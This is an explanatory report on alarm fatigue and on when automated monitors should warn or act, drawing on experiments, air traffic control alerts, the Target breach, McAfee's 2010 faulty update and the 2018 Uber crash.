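Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found less matching when they tested a wider range of alarms in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed an inspection point, where a monitor showed a green light if the product seemed sound and a red light if it did not. Students had five seconds to send each container back for reworking or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies.

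Every student had the same monitor, which caught 80% of the bad containers and had a false-positive rate of 40%. The researchers changed only the proportion of bad containers. Raising it from about 5% to about 82% raised the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. The students practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them how many alarms were true.

When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, 16 of 21 students answered nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten, another 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. The students who answered only some alarms tended to answer a larger share than the share that were true, for example 66% when half were true.

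The students gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. When most alarms were false, ignoring every alarm therefore earned the most points, and it left more time for the arithmetic. The false alarms led many students to do this, which was sensible in the experiment but would be dangerous in a real plant, where missing a true alarm can be far worse than wasting a batch.

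Manzey and colleagues recommend fully automating the response if operators cannot check an alarm and more than half of the alarms are true, since the operators would answer nearly all of them anyway. If fewer than half are true but a miss would do great harm, they recommend binding orders to respond to every alarm. The threshold of one half comes from the equal payments in the experiment. With other stakes it is C ÷ (C + L), where C is the loss from a wrong response and L is the loss from a miss, or about 9% if the loss from a miss is ten times as large.

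In three further experiments, students could check an alarm against other data that always gave the right answer, but checking took time away from their other work.

| Experiment | Students | Time to check one alarm | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No check available | Ignore |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Check |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Check |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with a third task to do | Ignore |

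Letting students check the alarms nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in the second experiment. When only 10% of alarms were true, students made the right decision after 98% of alarms. When 70% were true, they were right after only 82%, because they more often trusted the alarm without checking. The extra care slowed their other work. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about 19% fewer supply orders than in the first experiment.

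Almost doubling the time for a check made little difference, but adding a third task did. In the fourth experiment, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than nine in ten. Those whose alarms were true 30% of the time still usually checked.

The earlier arithmetic did not establish how steeply r, the share of true alerts that a reviewer catches in time, falls as false alarms increase. These results suggest that this depends on how easily the reviewer can check an alert and how much other work the reviewer has. A student for whom 10% of alarms were true saw about 42 alarms for every 100 containers and could check them all in less than six minutes, while the security team in the earlier example would need 84 hours to review a day's alerts. The fourth experiment is a better guide to how that team would respond because its workload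 was heavier, although it was still far easier than the team's job.

Manzey and colleagues also found that students were more willing to risk one kind of mistake than another, although both lost them the same number of points. When 90% of alarms were true, many students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container. When only 10% were true, they usually checked rather than accept a 10% risk of letting a bad container through. The researchers suggest that people may find it worse to err by ignoring an automated warning than by following it. A reviewer with that attitude would approve doubtful interventions rather than reject them, at least when checking is impossible.

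### Compliance, reliance and two kinds of error

One might expect false alarms and misses to damage trust in different ways. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance with a monitor's alerts from reliance on its silence. In principle, compliance should depend on how often an alert is true, and reliance on how often silence means there is no danger. A monitor that often gives false alarms but never misses a danger would then warrant little compliance but complete reliance.

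People adjust imperfectly to how often warnings are valid. In Meyer's *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, students sorted items in a simulated production process with the help of a warning light. They partly adapted to the light's reliability but kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that preceded a 2007 journal article, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether false alarms are worse than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball inside a box while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge showed a failure in half of them.

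One group had no aid, and another had a perfect aid that gave a spoken alert when a failure occurred. The false-alarm group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave alerts on 32 of the 40 safe trials. The miss group's aid never gave a false alarm but caught only 8 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students with a faulty aid which kind of mistake to expect.

| Group | Average response time to all failures | Average response time after a true alarm |
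|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.82 seconds | No alarms |
| Perfect aid | 0.42 seconds | 0.41 seconds |
| Aid with false alarms | 1.91 seconds | 1.69 seconds |
| Aid with misses | 0.88 seconds | 0.37 seconds |

On the gauge task, an aid with many false alarms was worse than no aid. It more than doubled the response time and made students less accurate. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, so they were not ignoring the voice. Dixon and colleagues think the students reread the gauge before pressing the key. The miss group knew that silence meant little, watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

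False alarms also appeared to reduce reliance. The false-alarm group's aid never missed a failure, so these students had no reason to look at the gauge while it was silent. Yet before any alarm had sounded in a trial, they controlled the ball less well than students with the perfect aid, presumably because they were still glancing at the gauge. Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. One explanation is that false alarms may damage trust in the aid as a whole because people notice them at once, whereas a miss may go unnoticed. The false-alarm group also heard 72 alarms to the miss group's eight, and the interruptions alone may have disturbed them.

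This is good evidence that false alarms can make a monitor less useful, but weaker evidence that they are generally worse than misses. Each group had only eight students, and on the joystick task the difference between the two faulty aids could have been due to chance. The false-positive rate was 80%, far above that of the monitors in the earlier examples. Misses also did little harm because each student had only one gauge to watch. A security analyst cannot read 100,000 events a day to make up for a poor detector, so misses would do much more harm than in the Illinois study, and the analyst might never discover them.

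Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found that students whose green lights were nearly always right relied on them whether or not the red lights were mostly false. The students were much more sensitive to misses. In the second experiment, they checked almost none of the green lights when 98% were right, but about 40% when 93% were right. With a third task to do, they checked only about 9% at the 93% level. But the researchers had not designed the experiments to separate the two kinds of trust, and changing the base rate changed the reliability of both the red and the green lights. Earlier studies that they cite also have conflicting results on whether false alarms reduce reliance.

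The dispute matters less when danger is very rare, because false alarms are then the only mistakes that a reviewer sees regularly.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Wickens, who took part in the joystick study, later looked for the cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers, who receive a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came closer than the required separation.

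Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses, or more losses of separation, which suggests that false alerts had not taught controllers to ignore true ones. The controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

The controllers' early responses help explain why the results differed from those in the laboratory. The controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could check the alert against what they knew. They resembled Manzey's students who could check an alarm, and the nurses who knew that a parent was beside the child. More than half of the alerts were true, so the controllers also had more reason to pay attention than a nurse on a ward where 1% of alarms were actionable. But a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect, and controllers at the facilities with more false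 alerts may have differed in training or traffic.

A lack of response does not by itself show that air traffic controllers have stopped listening. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the safety alerts examined, many of which were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. The Philadelphia hospital researchers avoided this problem by looking for actionable alarms that staff had missed.

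The controllers' good record in the 2009 study gives little assurance about systems where far more than 47% of alerts are false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts recorded over 11 months in the upper airspace of western Africa. It warns that if frequent false alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers may come to disregard those alarms too.

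### Choosing whether to trust an algorithm

Letting a monitor act is a different decision from responding to its alarms, and the closest experiments on it ask people to choose between an algorithm's judgement and a person's. In the forecasting tasks in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants could first watch the algorithm or a human forecaster make predictions. They then chose whose future predictions would determine their bonus.

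*Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it, and were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, than those who had not. This was true even when they had seen the algorithm outperform the human. Participants also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Choosing the human cost them money, so the choice is unlikely to have been a casual preference.

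Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people often gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice from a person. They point out that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms, though it studied the effect of seeing one err. The two findings are compatible if people start out willing to trust an algorithm and withdraw that trust when they see its mistakes.

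This difference matters for a monitor because its mistakes are easier to see than its successes. A customer whose payment is wrongly blocked complains, but when the monitor correctly blocks a fraud, the loss never happens and nobody can be certain that it would have. A manager may therefore see a long series of errors from a monitor that is doing more good than harm.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies on how to reduce this aversion. Participants with money at stake chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

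Letting people veto a monitor's interventions might make its authority acceptable in the same way. But a veto removes all of an intervention's benefit, while changing a forecast by a few points keeps most of the algorithm's information. An adjustable threshold for intervening is a closer parallel, since moving it a little changes only the borderline cases. The forecasting studies did not involve alarms, but it is reasonable to guess from them that a manager who could adjust the threshold would accept automatic action in the clear cases.

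### What happens when more automation fails

People who delegate more may also be less prepared to take over. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had depended on more of it performed worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

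In the four steps of authority, that boundary lies between "warn" and "recommend". When a monitor proposes a response, the person who must approve it has already handed over part of the thinking. Human approval therefore protects less against a wrong recommendation than the formal division of power suggests. An organisation may still have good reason to go beyond warnings, because better routine performance can outweigh worse recovery if failures are rare. The balance also depends on how much damage the failures do.

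### From operators to organisations

The participants in these experiments decided for themselves, one alarm or forecast at a time. An organisation sets a rule for thousands of alerts and can base it on records that no single operator sees. It need not match probabilities, and if its records show that alerts of a certain kind are worth acting on and that reviewers cannot tell the true ones from the false, it can order a response to all of them or automate the response.

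Unlike the participants, an organisation can also raise the alert threshold, give reviewers better data for checking alerts or reduce their other work. Results from the simulated chemical plant suggest that the last two can restore attention without any improvement in the monitor. A manager who sees staff ignoring alerts should therefore find out whether they have the time and information to check them before concluding that people are incapable of the task.

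The size of the laboratory effects probably does not carry over to real monitoring. A student who ignores alarms for half an hour to earn more points has not worked years of night shifts and has no patient or company to protect. Dangers were also far more common than in most real monitoring, occurring in half of the trials in the joystick study. The direction of an effect is more trustworthy when its explanation, such as the time needed to check an alarm, does not depend on the setting.

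Findings on algorithm aversion in individuals are harder to apply to organisations. The people who write a policy may have seen the monitor's errors and may lose confidence in it, as the forecasting participants did. A committee with good statistics might correct that reaction, or its members might reinforce it in one another. The participants also won or lost the bonus themselves, while a manager may suffer for a wrong intervention and gain nothing when the monitor prevents harm. Such a manager could refuse to let the monitor act even without being averse to algorithms.

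A trial in simulation mode is a sensible precaution, but it could produce both reactions. In the log, managers see each legitimate connection the monitor would have cut and the customer or colleague who would have complained. To judge the monitor fairly, they would need an equally detailed record of the attacks it would have stopped and how many of those their own analysts caught in time.

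## Malware detectors that warn or delete: Target in 2013 and McAfee in 2010

The theft of 40 million card numbers from the US retailer Target in 2013 is an unusually well-documented case of an attack that a monitor detected but nobody stopped. The monitor could have deleted the thieves' software, but Target's security team had limited it to warnings. McAfee's antivirus software had authority to act, and in 2010 it disabled thousands of computers by removing a file that Windows needs to run.

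### Two days' warning

*Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, 2014), a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that Target began installing a $1.6 million malware detector from the security firm FireEye about six months before the theft. According to Help Net Security's *Target failed to act on malware alerts and signs of breach*, the detector imitated Target's network so that malware would attack the imitation and be detected. Specialists in Bangalore watched Target's computers around the clock and reported anything suspicious to an operations centre in Minneapolis.

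The thieves entered Target's network on 12 November 2013 with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They tried their malware on a few tills and had infected most of the company's tills by 30 November, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses.

A till briefly holds card data unencrypted in its memory while it processes a payment. Jarvis and Milletary (2014), in *Inside a Targeted Point-of-Sale Data Breach*, found that the malware searched this memory, saved any card data in a file disguised as a Windows component, and moved the file to a server inside Target's network. A second program then sent the data to outside servers. FireEye's alerts were about this second program.

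The thieves installed three versions of the second program on 30 November and two more around midnight on 2 December, and the detector raised an alert each time. Riley and colleagues report that staff in Bangalore passed the first alert to Minneapolis, where nobody reacted. Data began to leave on 2 December, so Target had about two days' warning. On 12 December the US Justice Department told the company about suspicious payment card activity, and within three days Target had removed most of the malware. The thieves had also taken contact details for up to 70 million customers. By 1 February 2014, Target had spent more than $61 million on its response and faced over 90 lawsuits, according to BGR's *It Turns Out Target Could Have Easily Prevented Its Massive Security Breach*.

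### Why Target's team kept the decision

FireEye's product had an option to delete malware on detection. Two people who audited its performance after the breach told Bloomberg Businessweek that Target's security team had turned this option off. The long extract in ATM Marketplace's *Report says Target knew about the data breach, but did nothing* (2014) shows that both auditors were anonymous, as was the consultant who described the alerts of 30 November and their top urgency rating.

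Better evidence on the deletion option came later, in a court brief by banks and credit unions that sued Target (Financial Institution Plaintiffs, 2015). The brief cites sworn testimony, including a manager's in Target's security operations centre, that the company used FireEye's detection features but not its prevention features. The brief presents one side's case, but its account matches the auditors' on this point.

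The reasons reported at the time for turning off automatic deletion came from outsiders. Edward Kiledjian, the chief information security officer of Bombardier Aerospace, another FireEye customer, called the choice normal because a security team wants "that last decision point", but added that it obliges the team to find and neutralise infected computers quickly. Two security consultants, Shane Shook and John Strand, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned deletion off because the product was known to mistake harmless data for malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. "Vast majority" was their impression, and they gave no count.

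Shook and Strand also thought that Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day. Suppose it received 300 a day for six months, or 54,000, and that only the thieves' software was worth deleting. If automatic deletion would have saved Target the whole $61 million, it was worthwhile as long as wrong deletions cost less than about $1,130 each on average. Without hindsight, a company with a 1% chance of such a theft in six months could afford only about $11 per wrong deletion, and one blocked email to a supplier might cost more than that. On these assumptions, most of FireEye's customers were right to turn deletion off. The case for deletion is stronger if many of the other alerts were for real but minor malware, since deleting that does no harm.

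The plaintiffs' brief suggests fear of disrupting sales as another motive. Target made it much harder to change its systems during its most profitable season, from about October 2013 to January 2014. It disabled some features of its Symantec antivirus software until after Black Friday. When that software detected a password-stealing program on 26 November, Target put off the necessary changes to avoid disrupting Cyber Monday, the online shopping day, on 2 December. The stolen data started to leave Target's network that same day. A wrong intervention would have cost Target more during those weeks than at any other time of year, but a theft from the tills would also have exposed more cards.

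### Ignored, misjudged or never seen

Target's account differs from the one in Bloomberg Businessweek. In a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*, spokeswoman Molly Snyder said that a small amount of the intruders' activity had come to the team's attention and "was evaluated and acted upon", and that the team had decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up". The Financial Institution Plaintiffs say instead that Target never connected FireEye's detector to the application that sent alerts to its staff, and that nobody was monitoring the detector's output.

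Snyder's statement does not identify any alerts, so these accounts may concern different ones. On 25 November, Target received an alert about unauthorised activity on its tills, and an employee wrote in an email that it "looked kinda suspicious to me". That may be the activity the team evaluated. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a passage from the Bloomberg article saying that Target found FireEye's alerts when it searched its logs after the Justice Department's call. This fits better with the Minneapolis team never having read the alerts than with the team having considered and dismissed them.

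If staff read the alerts and dismissed them, alarm fatigue is a plausible explanation. FireEye's detector had labelled the threat "malware.binary", a generic name that gave an analyst little information. Shook said that security staff "get so many that they just don't respond to everything". Help Net Security mentions reports that the team did not yet trust the detector, having finished installing it only months earlier. But if nobody was watching the output, fatigue was not the cause, and Target had left its detector set to warn with nobody reading the warnings. Deloitte had told the company in April 2013 that it lacked dedicated roles for sorting and responding to advanced threats.

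The retailer Neiman Marcus is a clearer example of alarm fatigue. Hackers there set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff ignored because they took them for false positives (Dissent, 2014, *Target ignored its own warning system*).

Target's Symantec software had flagged the same server at about the same time, which could have confirmed the FireEye alerts. Suppose 1% of FireEye's alerts were true, and Symantec's software flagged half of all compromised servers but only 1% of healthy ones. If the two products' errors were independent, a server that both flagged would have about a one in three chance of being compromised. Few analysts would ignore a chance that high, but someone has to see both alerts and connect them.

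### Whether deletion would have stopped the thieves

Bloomberg Businessweek concluded that automatic deletion could have stopped the breach without human intervention. It would probably have removed the versions the thieves installed, since the detector raised an alert for each. But the thieves had little reason to disguise their program while nobody was deleting it. Jarvis and Milletary believe the thieves wrote much of it during the breach, and found that they changed what it did and where it sent the stolen data as they went along. The thieves could therefore also have responded if a version had been deleted.

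Suppose a detector recognises 90% of new versions of malware, and each attempt is independent. It will catch five versions in a row 59% of the time, but twenty in a row only 12% of the time. Thieves who learn from each failure would get past it more often.

The intruders might also have managed without the program that sent out the card data. It used the file-transfer tool built into Windows, which an intruder who controls a computer can run by hand. Deleting the program would have left the intruders inside the network and the separate malware on the tills still collecting card numbers.

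Deletion would therefore most likely have delayed the theft. A delay helps if staff use it to find the intruders, but Target's staff were not acting on the alerts. Deletion might even have postponed the discovery of the intrusion, because the Justice Department's warning concerned suspicious payment card activity, and nobody outside Target would have had that clue if no card data had left the company.

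Cutting off a compromised machine's network connections, usually called containment or isolation, would have been harder to get around. The till malware that Jarvis and Milletary examined sent its data to a single internal server. Isolating that server would have interrupted the theft whichever version of the sending program the thieves were using, though they could have set up another collection point. Isolation also leaves the files in place, so staff can reconnect the machine if the alert was false. The Senate Commerce Committee report suggests the related measure of allowing file transfers only to approved outside servers.

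Target could also have used a whitelist, which blocks every program the company has not approved and so does not have to recognise malware. The Chertoff Group, a security consultancy, recommended one in August 2013, but Target gave it low priority, which its chief information officer later called a "miss". A whitelist's false alarms are legitimate programs that nobody has approved yet. These should be rare on a till that runs the same software every day and common on an office computer.

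### McAfee's faulty update

On 21 April 2010, McAfee updated the virus descriptions that its antivirus software used. The update was meant to catch W32/wecorl.a, a virus that attacks important Windows system files. The new description was too broad and also matched a healthy system file, svchost.exe, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. The software then quarantined the file, moving it where Windows could not use it, or in some cases deleted it.

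Many other parts of Windows run inside svchost.exe. Microsoft warned that a computer without it might restart repeatedly, crash, or keep running with no network connection. Newton (2010) published Microsoft's notice the same day in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. The software gave no warning before it quarantined the file. In IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained*, John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, identified two failures, the lack of warning and the testing that should have caught the fault.

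McAfee could not say how many computers were affected. Deccan Herald's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk* estimates from online posts that at least thousands were, and possibly hundreds of thousands. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) says that police in Kentucky also reported problems.

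According to a customer's account of a meeting with a McAfee engineer, published in 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), the testing failed because a colleague of the engineer had altered the test environment to match a defence customer's computers and nobody had restored the standard version. McAfee therefore released the update without discovering how it affected an ordinary Windows XP machine.

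Some customers may not have known that they had given the software this much authority. The fault appeared only on computers with "Scan Processes on Enable" turned on, and McAfee said this setting was off by default. But the British support firm Centrality found that upgrading McAfee's central management program usually turned it on. An organisation can therefore move from "warn" to "act and report" without anyone deciding to.

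### Repairing ten thousand identical mistakes

Quarantine is reversible for an ordinary document, but here the software had removed a file that the computer needed to receive a correction. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, pointed out that the central management program had spread the faulty update quickly but could not undo it, because the affected machines had lost their network connections. Technicians had to visit each computer, usually with the repair tool on a flash drive, and some machines could not read the drive. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing 5,000 computers would take one person 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks.

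A long record of good performance would not have revealed this risk. McAfee released updates almost daily, and 404 Tech Support recalled only one failure like this in about four years, or roughly one in 1,400 updates. If such a failure costs a company $500,000, automatic quarantine has to prevent about $360 of damage a day to break even. Many large companies would probably accept that, but a hospital that has to turn patients away might not, even if automatic quarantine prevented more damage than it caused on average.

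Companies can limit the damage without giving up automatic quarantine. 404 Tech Support describes, among other measures, installing each update on a few varied computers first and releasing it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Customers had asked McAfee to automate this with a delay of, say, four hours. If 100 of a company's 10,000 computers had received the April update first, and somebody had noticed them crashing, the other 9,900 would have been safe. But those 9,900 would have lacked protection against the newest viruses during the delay. Pescatore advised letting other companies install updates first, but 404 Tech Support asked what would happen if everybody did that.

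McAfee also planned to add critical system files to a list of files that its software would not remove. That would have prevented the April failure, but it could also leave an infected system file in place. When the software flags one of those few files, it should ask a person what to do.

### Who paid for each mistake

McAfee's mistake harmed its customers more directly than it harmed McAfee. The company offered to repay home users' "reasonable expenses", such as a visit to a repair shop, and gave them two more years of its software. Business customers got a year's subscription to an automated security check. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) notes that security firms had sometimes insured customers against malware their products missed, but rarely compensated them for false positives. Those terms give a vendor more reason to prevent misses than wrong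 deletions, though both harm its customers.

Banks that had to replace the stolen cards sued Target to recover their costs. In December 2014, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let their negligence claim go ahead in *In re Target* (2014). The judge held that alleging Target had purposely disabled a security feature was enough on its own to plead a direct case of negligence. At that stage the court had to assume that the banks' allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that Target was negligent. The judge also did not identify the feature.

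Even so, the ruling makes keeping a person in charge less clearly the safe choice for a manager, because the decision to switch off a protection can become evidence against the company in court. The company could defend that decision much more easily if it had a written estimate of how many wrong deletions the feature would have caused.

### What security teams automate now

Recent research on security operations is mostly about choosing which alerts people should see. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on the subject. In the workflow it describes, software discards alerts that are probably harmless, ranks the rest, groups those that seem to come from one attack, and helps analysts interpret them, for example by summarising an incident. Junior analysts then do the first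 checks, and more senior ones investigate.

The survey cites a study of one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Even if human reviewers there caught just 20% of the true alerts, the earlier rule for choosing between acting and asking would justify acting on every alert only if a correct intervention prevented about 12,500 times as much harm as a wrong one caused, and few interventions could do that.

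Filtering helps, but even a good filter leaves a long queue. If one alert in 10,000 is true, and a filter discards 95% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones, about 500 of every 10,000 alerts remain, and roughly one in 530 of those is true. The filter also has authority to dismiss alerts without asking anyone, though it can't delete a file or disconnect a computer. If it discards a true alert, the analysts will never know.

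Tired analysts make similar cuts by hand. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity or rely too heavily on a product's own scores. All of these habits leave gaps that a skilled attacker can exploit. Skimming by severity might have helped at Target, where the alerts reportedly had FireEye's highest rating, unless hundreds of other alerts had it too.

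The survey also offers a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which hospital researchers lack. Fatigue is present when any of three measures exceeds a limit that the organisation has set: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, or the loss of accuracy during a shift. This definition is too broad. If nobody at Target was watching FireEye's output, its alerts would count as evidence of fatigue even though no analyst had seen them.

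There is less evidence on how well any of this works in practice. Only a few of the survey's 87 core studies come from working operations centres, and most of the others used public datasets or simulations. The survey's recommended measures for future studies include missed attacks, investigation time and analysts' workload, but not the harm done by a wrong block. The research can therefore help a team estimate how often its alerts are true and how many its analysts catch, but the team has to work out the harm from wrong interventions itself.

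Teams that automate their responses often use security orchestration, automation and response software, which carries out prepared steps when an alert meets certain conditions. A team can let some steps run immediately and require approval for others. Isolating one employee's laptop is a good candidate for automatic action because staff can usually undo it from a central console, but removing a system file from every computer in the company is a poor one.

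A team can also cap the number of machines that the software may isolate in an hour without a person's approval. With a cap of 20, an error like McAfee's would disconnect 20 computers instead of 10,000. But a fast-spreading attack would also reach the cap, and the software would then have to wait for approval when delay would do the most damage.

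## Uber's suppressed emergency brake and who was blamed

Waiting for a person can also fail when there are only seconds to act. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. When the software finally recognised that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene.

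Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a 2017 Volvo XC90. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

### From first detection to impact

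The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and predicted its path from its past positions and the usual goal of that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it.

This method had two weaknesses. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions. It also never assigned the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg was. The table shows how the software classified her.

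| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Moving along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
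| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around her; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

The software could have detected that Herzberg was walking across the road by comparing her successive positions. But each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It recognised the danger only when she reached the car's lane. By then the car had slowed slightly because it was approaching a right turn.

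### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of gravitational acceleration) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. No alert sounded when this second began. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, Uber suppressed action because it was concerned that false alarms would cause the car to make unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

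During that second the car did not even warn the operator, as a monitor at the "warn" step would have. Uber treated the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency, but she had to notice the emergency by herself.

Braking hard for no reason is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. It is unclear how many of these followed hard braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system that is still under development and expected to make errors.

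The rule for what happened after the one-second delay is harder to defend. If the danger remained and the permitted braking could still prevent a collision, the software braked as hard as it was allowed to. If braking within those limits couldn't prevent the collision, the software only sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, so the worst emergencies got the weakest braking. Fear of false alarms doesn't explain this well, because a hazard that was still there after a second of checking was more likely to be real than when it was first detected. The board concluded that this part of the design made testing on public roads more dangerous.

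A rough calculation suggests that the lost second was only part of the problem. The recorded speeds put the car about 73 feet from the point of impact when suppression began. Braking at a steady 0.71 g from there would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, which was more time than it had. Under that limit, braking at once would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit, and the higher limit would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

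### What Uber expected of the operator

Uber required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, and to watch the road. A camera inside the car showed that the operator in Tempe looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

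The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. Investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the streetlights lit the road well enough, although it looks very dark in the car's video. In a police test with the same car, an officer saw a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the road when the car was 637 feet from the impact site.

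The board called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of an automated system, usually because the system seldom fails. This is an extreme form of reliance. The operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. On the previous lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened.

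Uber had some evidence that its operators were not always watching the road. Managers rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. In autumn 2017, Uber removed the second employee from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. That person's main job had been to record unusual events on a laptop, a task that a new tablet had made easier. But the second employee had also helped watch the road, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention.

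The earlier rule for choosing between acting and asking can be applied to Uber's decision to suppress automatic braking. Suppose an operator catches every emergency while watching the road and none while looking down. An operator who looks down 34% of the time then catches at most 66%. If hitting a pedestrian does 1,000 times as much harm as braking hard for nothing, automatic braking is better as long as at least one in 341 of the emergencies the software recognises is real. With an operator who watches 95% of the time, the threshold is one in 51. Software still in development might have done worse than that, so Uber's decision depended on a false-alarm rate that it could measure.

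After the crash, Uber gradually shortened the suppression period and then removed it. It also allowed the software to brake hard even when braking would only lessen an impact. The company told investigators that false alarms had not increased. This is weak evidence that the original fear was unfounded, because the new tests ran at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while those in Tempe had run at up to 45 mph, and Uber had changed much of the software at the same time.

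Better prediction might have mattered more than faster braking. When Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, so it would not have needed emergency braking.

### Why Volvo's brakes were off

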